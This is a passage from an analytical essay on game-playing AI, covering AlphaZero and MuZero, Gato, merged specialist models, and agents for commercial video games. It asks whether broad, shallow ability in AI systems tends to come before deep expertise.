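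The dispute over hardware is harder to settle. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that AlphaZero may have had an advantage because it ran on four chips built for neural networks, which Stockfish couldn't use. Silver and colleagues say each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, but that doesn't make the two machines equally powerful. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so a moderate hardware advantage probably doesn't explain the result.

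The Go result has a different limitation. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, 700,000, even though that version used symmetry to get eight times as much data. The matches didn't include a stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained for 3.1 million steps over 40 days. They show that the general method learned Go at least as well from the same number of steps, but not that it surpassed DeepMind's best Go program.

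All of these results are now historical. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to its fast search, so the best-known specialist program now used part of the approach that had beaten it. DeepMind had already moved on to MuZero, which matched AlphaZero's rating in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Later work, cited in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), extended MuZero to environments with an element of chance and to video compression.

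### Fifty-seven games, fifty-seven networks

In these games, replacing human knowledge with computation made the method more general without reducing its depth. AlphaZero played better than Stockfish without the chess expertise that Stockfish's programmers had built in, and MuZero was no weaker than AlphaZero even though it was not given a simulator.

But each network played only one game. In their announcement for DeepMind, *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues called AlphaZero "a single system" that had mastered three games, but the *Science* paper states that they trained a separate instance for each. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board described by 119 layers of data and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves. The Go network takes a 19 × 19 board described by 17 layers and chooses among 362 moves, so you couldn't give the chess network a Go position without rebuilding its input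 and output.

MuZero also learned 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console, again with a separate training run for each. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median of 2,041%. MuZero beat the previous best method in 42 games and scored at or above the human level in 51. It did very badly in the other six, including a score of zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* and worse than random play in *Skiing* and *Solaris*. A product that bundled the 57 networks would have vastly superhuman scores in many games and almost no ability in a few.

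MuZero trains a separate network for each game, so having learned fifty-seven games doesn't make the fifty-eighth easier, and each new game takes roughly as much computation as the last. An Atari game took 12 hours on 40 chips, and each board game required over a thousand chips.

### DreamerV3: more than 150 tasks

A later algorithm, DreamerV3, achieved the same kind of generality over a much wider range of tasks. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues applied it with one fixed configuration to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment. It uses sequences generated by that model to train one network to act and another to judge the outcomes, whereas MuZero searches before each action.

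One obstacle to a single configuration is that rewards differ enormously in size from task to task. DreamerV3 compresses them with the function:

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69, while a reward of a million becomes 13.8, so the same settings can work for both. When Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time, they found each was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. The algorithm's breadth therefore came partly from combining remedies for different problems.

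Using one general algorithm again sacrificed little depth. With the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on Atari using a fraction of the computing power, and set new records on two collections of robot-control tasks. On 16 games with randomly generated levels, it only matched the best tuned specialist. EfficientZero kept the record on a version of Atari limited to two hours of play, though it used a different procedure for resetting levels.

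DreamerV3 is best known as the first algorithm to find diamonds in the building game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations or a specially designed sequence of lessons. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the task only occasionally and as inconsistent across tasks. Both accounts can be true, because an agent that finds a diamond at some point in training may still fail in most games.

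DreamerV3 learns a separate model and policy for each task, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. Its developers, Hafner and colleagues, list a single model across domains as future work.

### Was AlphaZero a discontinuity?

AlphaZero may have been a sudden leap in playing many games with one algorithm, but AI Impacts asks whether anyone had tried to improve on that measure before. If few people had, the leap would be weak evidence of jumps near AGI, for the reason Christiano gave about evolution. AI Impacts did not investigate how much earlier effort there was. It said it would expect more jumps near AGI if AlphaZero turned out to be a large jump on a measure people had been working on, but only modestly more, because this would be a single case among many areas of progress.

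Some people had already been working on general game-playing programs. The *Science* paper cites research on them from 1996 and 2005, and calls a program that can learn to master any game a longstanding ambition of the field. Luo and colleagues explain that a general game-playing program keeps the same reasoning machinery when the formal description of the game changes. Silver and colleagues describe these earlier programs as "comparatively weak". So AI Impacts' condition is at least partly met, although chess alone had attracted decades of work. But nobody has shown that the leap was large in AI Impacts' sense. That would require a score for general play fixed in advance and a record of how fast that score had been rising.

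The same history offers some support for the view that broad, shallow ability comes first. Programs that could play many games weakly existed before a method that could learn several games at champion level. The narrowness of AlphaZero's networks also fits the causal claim. Each training run rewarded success at only one game, so it produced an expert at that game, and there was no reason to expect breadth.

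A critic can answer that the strong method didn't develop out of the weak general programs. DeepMind started with a program specialized for Go, removed what was specific to Go, and reached champion level at two more games without releasing anything mediocre in between. The networks were mediocre players for part of their training, but AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after only four hours. If the target is what the developers wanted, rather than what each training run rewarded, then DeepMind aimed for generality and got depth straight away.

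The critic can also point out that this method suits a company that adds expert skills one at a time, training a new network for each. It works best when results can be scored easily and exactly and practice is unlimited, which is true of board games but not of most paid work. Customers also get no help with a task until the company has trained a network for it.

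## Atari, Gato and merged specialists: one network for many tasks

A company could train one network on all its tasks instead of a new network for each. Because the tasks share the same weights, what the network learns from one is available in the others, but a change to the weights that helps with one task can harm another. Researchers call this harm negative transfer. If it is usually large, a generalist will be mediocre at tasks where specialists are already expert, but if it is small, there is less reason to expect a broad network to be shallow.

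### Why sharing weights can lower scores

Suppose a network learns two simple games by imitating an expert at each. The player must steer towards blocks in the first game, where they are platforms, and away from them in the second, where they are obstacles. The network has a single weight, which sets the probability *p* of steering towards a block in both games.

Under the usual training rule, each example from the platform game pushes this weight up with a strength of 1 − *p*, and each example from the obstacle game pushes it down with a strength of *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the pushes are 0.4 up and 0.6 down, so the weight falls. The pushes balance at *p* = 0.5, where the network makes the right move half the time in each game. Two separate networks, one for each game, would each make the right move close to 100% of the time.

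In a real network, each task pushes on every weight, and the full list of its pushes is the task's gradient with the sign reversed. Two tasks conflict if the products of their pushes on each weight add up to a negative number. For instance, if one task pushes two weights by +3 and +1 and the other pushes them by −3 and +1, the sum is −9 + 1 = −8. Training on both adds the pushes and moves the weights by 0 and +2, so the network makes progress only where the tasks agree.

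Games also reward players on very different scales. If larger rewards made every push from the platform game nine times as strong, *p* would settle at 0.9. The network would then be right 90% of the time in the platform game and 10% in the obstacle game, still averaging 50%. Sharing weights can therefore make a network good at one game and bad at another as easily as it can make it mediocre at both, which is one reason developers rescale rewards, as DreamerV3 does.

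The conflict would disappear if the network had one more weight, which raised *p* in the platform game and lowered it in the obstacle game. Training on either game would move this weight in the same direction, so the network could master both. The network would need to tell the games apart and have enough capacity to treat them differently. A small network trained on hundreds of tasks may run out of capacity.

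Sharing a network can also help, because both games require finding the blocks on the screen. If each game supplies 10,000 examples, a shared network can learn to do this from all 20,000, which would cut the random error in a simple estimate by about 30%. The benefit should be largest when tasks have a lot in common and examples are scarce.

### One network for 41 Atari games

DeepMind's Agent57 sets the standard for specialists on the 57 Atari games. In 2020, it became the first system to beat the benchmark human score in all of them, including the six where MuZero had fallen short. It learned a range of strategies, from ones that mostly explore to ones that mostly collect points, and learned when to use each. This helped in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. But Agent57, like MuZero, needed a newly trained network for every game.

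Multi-Game Decision Transformers (2022) used a single network. It builds on an approach, which Luo and colleagues describe, that treats playing a game as predicting a sequence. The network receives past screens, past actions and a desired score, and predicts the next action of a player who would achieve that score. Setting a high desired score brings out the best play in the training data, but can't produce skills that no player in the data had.

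The network trained on 41 games and played them at close to the human level, well below the best specialists. Its developers also held out five games and trained it further on a small amount of data from each. It did better than networks trained from scratch on the same data, so it had learned something reusable from the earlier games. This tests how quickly the network learns a new game, which is easier than playing one without practice.

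### Gato

DeepMind's Gato extended the idea beyond Atari. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes a single network, with one set of weights, trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converted text, images, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens, the small units that language models process, and learned to predict the tokens it should output. For the control tasks, it learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents.

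Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, or about 75%. Two groups of simulated control tasks show how this breadth changed at higher levels:

| Share of the expert score | Meta-World (robot-arm tasks) | DeepMind Control Suite (tasks such as balancing and walking) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 44 of 45 tasks (98%) | 21 of 30 tasks (70%) |
| Over 80% | 35 of 45 tasks (78%) | 18 of 30 tasks (60%) |
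| Over 90% | 3 of 45 tasks (7%) | Not stated |

The robot-arm results are close to what the shallow-first claim predicts. Gato reached half of the expert score on nearly all of these tasks but exceeded 90% on very few. Its results in the other group were more uneven, with scores above 80% on 18 tasks, at or below 50% on nine, and in between on three. Gato is still the closest example here of an agent that developers deliberately made broad, and it usually did worse than the specialists it copied.

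On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 games. When DeepMind trained a network of the same size only on Atari, it beat the average human in 44. That network was also a generalist, playing 51 games with one set of weights, so adding the non-Atari tasks caused much of the gap. The reason could be conflict between tasks, a lack of capacity, or less practice, because Gato spent only part of its training on Atari.

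A later agent of the same kind did much worse in some games. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) compares its agent with the experts that supplied the training data, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's score. The agent reached 71% in *Bank Heist*, but 17% in *Asterix*, 9% in *Assault*, 7% in *Alien*, 5% in *Amidar* and less than 1% in *Asteroids*. If "modest competence" means 30% on this scale, the agent reached it in only one of these six games.

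But sharing a network doesn't always reduce performance this much. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) trained one network on many robot tasks. In simulation, it performed at most 10% worse than single-task experts in every family of tasks except tower building. The experts also had an advantage because they received the exact state of the simulation, while RoboCat worked from images.

Gato and its successor support the shallow-first claim less strongly than their scores suggest. Both learned by imitating expert agents that already existed for individual tasks, so this kind of breadth depends on existing depth. The breadth figures also cover only tasks that the agents had trained on.

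### MARSHAL: equal practice in every game

A fair test of sharing one network across tasks should give the generalist as much practice at each task as the specialists had. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came close to this with language models in *MARSHAL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, as it played against itself or, in cooperative games, with itself. They trained one specialist each for tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and Mini Hanabi (a small cooperative card game), plus a generalist for all three.

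Each specialist trained on 128 records of play per update, while the generalist trained on 384, with 128 from each game. All the models received 200 updates. A win at tic-tac-toe was worth one point and a perfect game of Mini Hanabi was worth four, so Yuan and colleagues doubled the tic-tac-toe reward to narrow the gap. They also measured success separately for each game and playing position, so that a player who moves second isn't compared with one who moves first.

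They then tested every model on the three training games and on a harder game related to each. In the table below, 0 is the worst performance observed and 100 is the theoretical best. Scores for competitive games are averaged across playing first and playing second.

| Game | Tic-tac-toe specialist | Kuhn poker specialist | Mini Hanabi specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 47.7 | 39.6 | 53.1 |
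| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 50.8 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 45.0 | 55.6 | 54.3 |
| Connect Four (held out) | 22.8 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 20.0 |
| Leduc hold'em (held out) | 43.0 | 63.0 | 46.2 | 54.6 |
| Simple Hanabi (held out) | 29.8 | 29.4 | 33.9 | 36.8 |
| Average | 39.7 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 43.1 |

The generalist was slightly worse than each specialist at the specialist's own game, except in Kuhn poker, where the gap looks large mostly because of the scale. Against a perfect opponent, the generalist lost an average of 0.128 chips per game and the specialist lost 0.105. Players win or lose one or two chips per game, and each model played 1,000 games, so luck alone could easily explain the difference.

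The generalist had the highest average over all six games, though the poker specialist was only half a point behind. On the harder games, the generalist beat every specialist at Simple Hanabi but came second at Leduc hold'em and third at Connect Four. So with equal practice, sharing weights across three games reduced performance very little.

The specialists also improved at games they hadn't practised. In Mini Hanabi, where the maximum score is four points, the original model averaged 1.20, the Mini Hanabi specialist 2.22, and the tic-tac-toe specialist 2.02. Training on tic-tac-toe therefore produced about 80% of the gain that came from training on Mini Hanabi itself.

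Part of this transfer was just learning to finish an answer in time. The models lose if their answers run too long, and training penalised long answers. When Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty, the tic-tac-toe specialist lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games this way, up from 9.6%, and its score fell from 50.5 to 38.2.

None of these models was expert, even at the simplest game. A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe, but the tic-tac-toe specialist and the generalist both lost more often than they won against the stronger of two search programs. The experiment therefore shows that sharing a network across games reduces performance only a little at a modest level of skill, but not whether this would still be true near expert level.

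### SEAgent: separate training, then one model

The same question arises for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAgent*, trained an existing agent of this kind, UI-TARS, on five applications. A language model invented practice tasks of increasing difficulty, and another model judged each step. They compared three ways of training:

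- **Separate specialists.** They trained one agent for each application.
- **Joint training.** They trained one agent on all five applications from the start.
- **Specialists first.** They collected 3,500 successful recordings from the five specialists and trained one new model to imitate them, a process called distillation. They then trained this model further by reinforcement learning on all five applications.

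The table gives success rates on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use.

| Agent | VS Code | GIMP | Impress | VLC | Writer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS before training | 13.0% | 23.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Joint training | 36.2% | 39.7% | 19.9% | 31.4% | 26.1% | 30.6% |
| Separate specialists | 37.7% | 38.5% | 22.0% | 33.3% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Specialists first | 40.5% | 42.3% | 22.7% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
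| Humans | 73.9% | 73.1% | 80.9% | 70.6% | 73.9% | 74.5% |

Joint training did worse than separate specialists in every application except the image editor GIMP. Sun and colleagues found the same overall order with two other reinforcement-learning methods. Joint training scored 21.0% with one and 19.6% with the other, while the specialists scored 21.8% with both. The agreement between three methods makes it more likely that joint training really lowers performance, but the difference was small.

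The individual differences may be due to chance. GPT-4o's score of 4.35% in the code editor VS Code fits one success in 23 tasks. If there are 23 tasks, three runs give 69 attempts, and the specialist's lead over joint training in VS Code is one success.

The best-performing agent learned from recordings made by five trained specialists and then practised on all five applications itself. It also had the most total training, so a jointly trained agent with the same amount of practice might have closed some of the gap. The result is still useful to developers because it shows that a single model can absorb separately learned skills without losing them, though the agent's overall success rate was less than half that of humans.

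### Merging specialists

Larger experiments support the same conclusion. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one model that handles text and images. The specialists covered science and mathematics, questions about images, reading documents, finding items on a computer screen, and understanding physical scenes.

Specialising weakened some of the original model's other skills. The science specialist scored 72.9 in its own field, up from 58.3, but its score for finding items on a screen fell from 51.3 to 15.9. To recover the lost skills, Chang and colleagues first merged the specialists by a kind of averaging. They calculated how each specialist's weights differed from the original model's, randomly dropped some of the changes and scaled up the rest to compensate, then added a fifth of each specialist's total change to the original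 weights.

Without further training, this merged model outscored a model trained on examples from all five fields at once. Chang and colleagues then improved it by on-policy distillation, in which the student produces its own answers and the appropriate specialist corrects them. Ordinary imitation trains a student only on situations its teacher got into, so the student may not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

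| Model | Average score over the five fields |
|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 |
| Supervised training on all fields together | 65.9 |
| Five specialists merged, no further training | 67.6 |
| Merged model after a short distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each field | 70.9 |

The final model came within about one point of the best specialists, and it beat the specialist at understanding physical scenes, 57.1 to 56.0. The comparison with joint training is less fair because the jointly trained model had only supervised training, whereas every specialist finished with reinforcement learning. The gap between 65.9 and 69.8 therefore combines the benefits of specialising first and of a different kind of training.

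### When the teachers disagree

*Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where specialists conflict severely. It used browser games that pause while the model decides. The student was a model with about four billion weights that saw only screenshots and instructions. Its teachers were hand-written programs that could read the exact positions of objects in each game.

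One student learned when to act from *Boxel Rebound*, in which the player jumps over hazards, and *Stack*, in which the player drops blocks onto a tower. Yi and colleagues then tested it on *GeoDash*, a jumping game it had not trained on. Another student learned to steer from *Breakout*, *NS-Shaft* and *Cubefield*, and they tested it on *Doodle Jump*. The player must steer towards platforms in *NS-Shaft* but away from blocks in *Cubefield*, which is the conflict in the two-game example above.

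The following results are successes in 30 runs on the first task in each test game:

| Training | GeoDash | Doodle Jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Best specialist from a single game | 14 | 6 |
| Imitation of all the teachers | 11 | 2 |
| The same, plus corrections with equal weight for every teacher | 7 | 8 |
| The same, plus corrections weighted by compatibility | 26 | 24 |

Weighting every teacher's corrections equally made the student worse at *GeoDash*, because the timing that suits *Stack* interferes with the timing of jumps. To find out which teachers conflict, Yi and colleagues trained a small visual specialist for each source game and tested it on every source game. A specialist with large errors overall received less weight. The corrections from *Boxel Rebound* received a weight of 1.69, and those from *Stack* received 0.31.

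Averaging the weights of specialists had worked very well for Chang and colleagues but was unreliable here. The best such method succeeded in 19 of 30 runs at *GeoDash*, but in *Doodle Jump* several methods left the character bouncing on its first platform because the opposing steering habits cancelled out. How much performance is lost by sharing one network depends heavily on which tasks are combined.

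The student failed all 30 runs of the second task in both games, as did every other method. The test made success practically impossible, so these failures don't show that the student's skill was shallow. Each run allowed 100 decisions, and the first task already took about 75 to 80. In *GeoDash*, the required score rose from 50 to 100, but an agent continuing at the same pace would reach only about 65 before the run ended. In *Doodle Jump*, the requirement rose from 200 to 500, and the same pace would give about 260.

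Progress before the limit is more informative. The student got 58.0% of the way to the second target in *GeoDash*, slightly less than the best competing method's 59.6%. Luo and colleagues report that it reached 39.4% in *Doodle Jump*, compared with 24.3% for the best competitor.

The successes on the first task don't show great depth either. The target in *GeoDash* was low enough that a program that ignored the screen and jumped at a fixed rhythm reached it in 16 of 30 runs. The student did use what it saw, since its successes fell from 26 to one when Yi and colleagues froze the image.

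### Which came first?

In both SEAgent and the merging experiment by Chang and colleagues, the developers made the best generalist by training specialists on separate tasks and then combining them, which is the opposite order from the one the shallow-first claim describes. Before they were combined, the specialists were each good at one thing and often poor at others. The browser-game student was made in a similar way, although its specialists began as programs written by people. The technique is also used outside the laboratory. According to Chang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, used on-policy distillation from several teachers.

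A defender of the shallow-first claim can reply that breadth did come first, and that specialising only deepened an existing ability. Every trained specialist in these experiments began as a broadly pretrained model with some weak ability. UI-TARS could already complete between 4% and 23% of the tasks in each application before Sun and colleagues trained it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the two specialists with the highest average scores had also gone through supervised training in several fields before they specialised.

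That reply is partly right, but accepting it means giving up part of the forecast, which is that broad, weak ability will gradually become broad, strong ability. In these experiments, ability became strong in one area at a time, sometimes at the expense of other skills, and became broad again only when developers merged the results. Developers who want a generally useful system can therefore still have good reasons to train specialists along the way.

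If a company releases only the merged model, its customers will see one model improve at many things at once, even if the company developed each improvement separately. Scores for released models can therefore support the claim that products gain broad, shallow ability before deep ability, without showing that the underlying abilities developed in that order.

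## Agents for commercial video games: what carries over to new games

Gato and most of the merged specialists were scored on tasks they had trained on. Commercial video games are convenient for testing agents on unfamiliar tasks because there are thousands of games, each with its own look, rules and controls. Several groups have each trained a single network on dozens or hundreds of games and then tested it on others.

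### One set of controls for every game

AlphaZero's chess network couldn't accept a Go position without new inputs and outputs. By contrast, people play all computer games with the same screen, keyboard and mouse, and the newer agents do too. At each step, the agent's network receives the latest screen image and some record of what has happened so far, and outputs a key press, a mouse movement or a click.

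*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent with three basic actions: moving the mouse by a given distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. It can also wait, or stop to reason in words. Recordings of play therefore have the same format in every game, so ByteDance could combine them with each other and with records of agents using ordinary software.

The games share the format, but the same key may do different things in each. Luo and colleagues point out that an instruction to gather a resource makes sense in many games, but an agent in an unfamiliar game still has to recognise the resource, find out what can be done with it and press the right keys.

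Low-level control also requires a lot of data. ByteDance found that when agents were trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, those using the basic actions did no better in *Minecraft* than those using higher-level commands. They did better only when trained on a much larger dataset drawn from many sources.

Human play is harder to imitate because players hold keys down. In ByteDance's recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one, so a network could reach that accuracy by always repeating its last action, yet make no progress in a game. ByteDance therefore gives each action a weight of (1/2)^(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of steps for which the action has stayed the same. Ten steps of holding one key have a total weight of about 2 instead of 10, while a switch to a new key has a weight of 1.

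### SIMA 2, Game-TARS and NitroGen

Three well-known agents for commercial video games differ in what they learn from and in whether they can follow instructions. Two of them are SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, and NitroGen, from NVIDIA and several universities.

| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Keyboard and mouse | Gamepad |
| Main data | Demonstrations in several 3D worlds, plus generated feedback | Over 20,000 hours of play, plus images, text and computer-use records | 40,000 hours of public video from over 1,000 games |
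| Language instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test on new games | Worlds held out of training | Browser games, a shooter and a 3D simulator | Further training on a held-out game |

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) extracted players' actions automatically from public videos in which an overlay shows the buttons being pressed. This gave them far more games than anyone could record by hand. However, the NitroGen model learns only to act as a player might, given the last few moments on screen, so it can't take on a task described to it.

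For Game-TARS, ByteDance recorded players' reasoning as well as their actions. It asked them to think aloud at three or more key moments a minute, transcribed what they said and matched each thought to the action that followed. Game-TARS therefore reasons in words only at some steps, which saves time.

Game-TARS succeeded about twice as often in *Minecraft* as the best earlier agents, which specialized in that game, though its success rate may still be low. A generalist can therefore beat specialists, at least when it has much more data. ByteDance says that in unseen 3D browser games, Game-TARS is close to the generality of people new to those games. It also outscored the general-purpose models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests based on first-person shooters, but those models date from 2025 and have much stronger successors.

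NitroGen's main result is that it learns new games better than networks trained from scratch. The conference version of *NitroGen* (2026) reports a success rate up to 52% higher on unseen games. This figure is a relative gain, and it is the best case rather than the average. With that gain, if a network trained from scratch succeeded at 25% of tasks, NitroGen would succeed at 38%. Like the Atari network tested on five held-out games, NitroGen had learned something reusable, but it still needed practice in the new game.

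Without such practice, agents that learn by imitation have done poorly. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), which presents a competing agent, compares three of them on five test games. NitroGen averaged 0.064. Open-P2P, which learned from over 8,300 hours of human play, averaged 0.037, and GameScaling, which learned from 1,600 hours, averaged 0.135. GameScaling's lead comes mostly from one shooting game, where it scored 0.314 with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.724. On the other four games, GameScaling averaged 0.090 and NitroGen 0.076.

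*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026) claims a high level of competence for Open-P2P only in simple games that need little planning.

### What counts as new

Researchers use "held out" to describe several different tests. Luo and colleagues distinguish between new maps, new modes and new games, and treat new tasks within a familiar game separately.

| Held out of training | What usually stays the same | What success shows |
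|---|---|---|
| A level or map | Controls, rules and goals | The agent hasn't just memorised layouts |
| A quest | Controls, rules and much of the scenery | It can do new tasks in a familiar game |
| A mode | The title and its general look, while rewards, opponents or rules change | Its skill survives some change in the rules |
| A whole game | Perhaps common conventions, such as how characters move | Something carries over between games |

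Even small changes to a game can make an agent fail. Luo and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which networks trained on one mode of an Atari game could fail in another mode of the same game. But success in a new game doesn't necessarily show that an agent has understood any unfamiliar rule, since it may be using familiar skills of navigation or handling objects.

It also matters whether the agent may practise before the test. According to *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, an agent called Lumine transfers across 3D open worlds with extra training in each game. This kind of transfer is useful to a developer who has recordings of the new game, but not to a customer who needs a task done immediately.

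Gamer, a 2026 agent, did well on a narrow kind of held-out test. Luo and colleagues describe three stages of training:

1. Gamer continued its pretraining on about 2,400 hours of play, from public collections and the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*.
2. It learned to follow instructions from about 1,000 hours of annotated play in *Honkai: Star Rail*.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning, with rewards for goals that software could verify.

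Gamer's developers held out two side quests and measured the share of milestones it completed in each. Between the first and last stages, that share rose from 34.4% to 80.0% in one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% in the other, so the share of missed milestones fell by more than two-thirds in both. Luo and colleagues note that the quests were new but belonged to the game in which Gamer had trained most. The result shows that concentrated training can deepen skill across one game, including in parts the agent hasn't practised, but it gives no evidence about a different game.

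### 120 training runs

Gamer builds on a more systematic experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Scaling in Games*, which Luo and colleagues summarise. The experiment used continued pretraining, which here meant training an already pretrained model further on recordings of people playing games, to produce a model called GameScaling. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Game2Player* that the recordings came to up to 1,600 hours from 80 games.

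Zhang and colleagues compared 120 configurations that differed in amount of data, diversity of worlds and model size. Larger collections of games usually contain more hours too, so an ordinary comparison can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data. They also distinguished between the worlds in the training data, related worlds and distant ones.

Luo and colleagues found that more data improved performance in the training worlds, while more variety improved performance in related worlds but helped only a little in distant ones. In the first phase of training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped across many worlds. In the second, they learned about particular worlds, which helped only in the training worlds and related ones. The researchers give the direction of each effect but not its size, so it isn't clear how much ability the first phase produced.

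A toy calculation shows how two such phases could arise. Suppose an agent must both handle the controls and understand the world to succeed, and its probability of success is the product of the two skills.

| Stage | Controls | Understanding of training worlds | Understanding of distant worlds | Success in training worlds | Success in distant worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6% | 6% |
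| After the interface phase | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24% | 24% |
| After the world phase | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 72% | 24% |

If ten worlds out of a hundred are in the training data and the rest are distant from them, the share of worlds where the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time rises from zero to 100% in the first phase. The share where it succeeds at least 70% of the time stays at zero until the second phase and then reaches only 10%.

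A defender of the shallow-first claim can point out that the models gained an ability that worked widely before they became good at anything in particular. A developer who stopped training between the phases would have a weak generalist, and further training would add depth.

But under the forecast, broad, shallow ability should also deepen into broad, strong ability, and in this experiment only some of it did. A developer who wanted an agent to do well in a distant world would have to add that world, or one like it, to the training data. Doing this for one world after another would produce a profile like system B's on top of a weak general base.

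The small benefit in distant worlds suggests that 80 games are far too few for every new game to resemble one that the model has seen. That may eventually change if developers keep adding games, because how distant a new game is depends on which games are already in the collection.

It is also doubtful that the first phase produced even modest competence. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of GameScaling with nine billion weights on two sets of unfamiliar browser games. It got 9.6% and 23.6% of the way to its goals, while Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model of the same size with no added game training, got 14.3% and 30.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the two models used different software to play.

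We also can't infer much about the effect of the training target from the order of the phases. All the models learned by continued pretraining on recorded play, and the mix of recordings is enough to explain why they learned the interface first. If 1,600 hours were split equally among 80 games, every hour would contain practice with the controls, but only 20 hours would concern any one game. Models would probably learn the controls first even if nobody wanted a generalist.

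*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) measures the benefit of variety in a related task, predicting the next screen instead of playing. Networks were pretrained on up to 20 games and then given 1,000 recorded steps of human play in five new games. A network pretrained on two recordings from each of 20 games then predicted 34.0% of the new screens perfectly, compared with 29.2% for a network pretrained on a similar amount of data from only four games.

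None of the networks predicted more than 3% of screens perfectly before studying the new games. Varied pretraining helped them learn new games without teaching them in advance how those games work. This experiment covers only five new games and one pretraining run per network, so the five-point difference may not be reliable.

### Game2Player: training on 518 games

Jiang and colleagues trained on many more games than Zhang and colleagues, but on fewer hours of play. Of 568 games from the web, they used 518 for training and held out 50, which they call PlayerBench. They also tested their models on the 34 games of GameWorld, which other researchers had chosen and built independently.

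A coding agent adapted each game so that software could read the game's internal state and measure progress towards a goal. In one mining game, progress rises with each delivery of iron, and the player succeeds by buying a drill. Two other agents then played the games and reported faults. One looked at screenshots, and the game paused while it decided what to do. The other wrote a program for each game that could read the positions of visible objects directly and play in real time.

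The recordings totaled 307 hours, and the programs supplied 87.7% of the training examples. Most of the examples therefore came from specialists, as they had for Gato, but here the specialists were programs that a general-purpose AI had written.

Many moments in a game don't contribute to progress, so Jiang and colleagues gave more weight to the last few actions before each rise in progress and less to unproductive repetition. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the weighted examples. The next table shows the model's average progress towards the goals before and after training, with and without reasoning in words before each action.

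| Test | Reasoning in words | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayerBench (same collection) | Off | 16.2% | 28.6% | 12.4 |
| PlayerBench (same collection) | On | 14.3% | 31.2% | 16.9 |
| GameWorld (independent) | Off | 28.7% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| GameWorld (independent) | On | 30.0% | 53.1% | 23.1 |

The results without reasoning resemble the two phases found by Zhang and colleagues. Progress on PlayerBench kept rising until the end of training, while progress on GameWorld levelled off about a third of the way through. The later training still helped, but mainly on new games from the same collection as the training games.

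Some of what carried over was clearly skill with the controls. In *Give Up*, a platform game held out of training, how far the character runs and jumps depends largely on how long the player holds a key. Before training, a smaller version of the original model specified how long to hold the key for 1% of its key presses and made 12.3% of the possible progress. After training, it specified a duration for 47% of its key presses and made 92.5% of the possible progress. It received the same written instructions both times.

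With reasoning switched on, the gain on GameWorld becomes larger than the gain on PlayerBench, which seems to contradict the idea that later benefits stay local. Reasoning added only 1.3 points on GameWorld before the game training, but 19.2 points afterwards.

A likely explanation is that the original model could already reason about unfamiliar games but couldn't act on its conclusions. In the toy calculation, better understanding helps little when control is poor. Raising understanding from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 12 percentage points to the success rate if control is 0.2, and 48 if control is 0.8. On this account, game training gave the model the control it lacked, and much of its understanding had already come from general pretraining.

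This supports the shallow-first claim, because a broad ability learned elsewhere became useful in many new games at once. But it also supports Ngo's concern that a skill may add little until others are in place, because a developer who looked only at the original model's scores would have seen almost no value in its reasoning.

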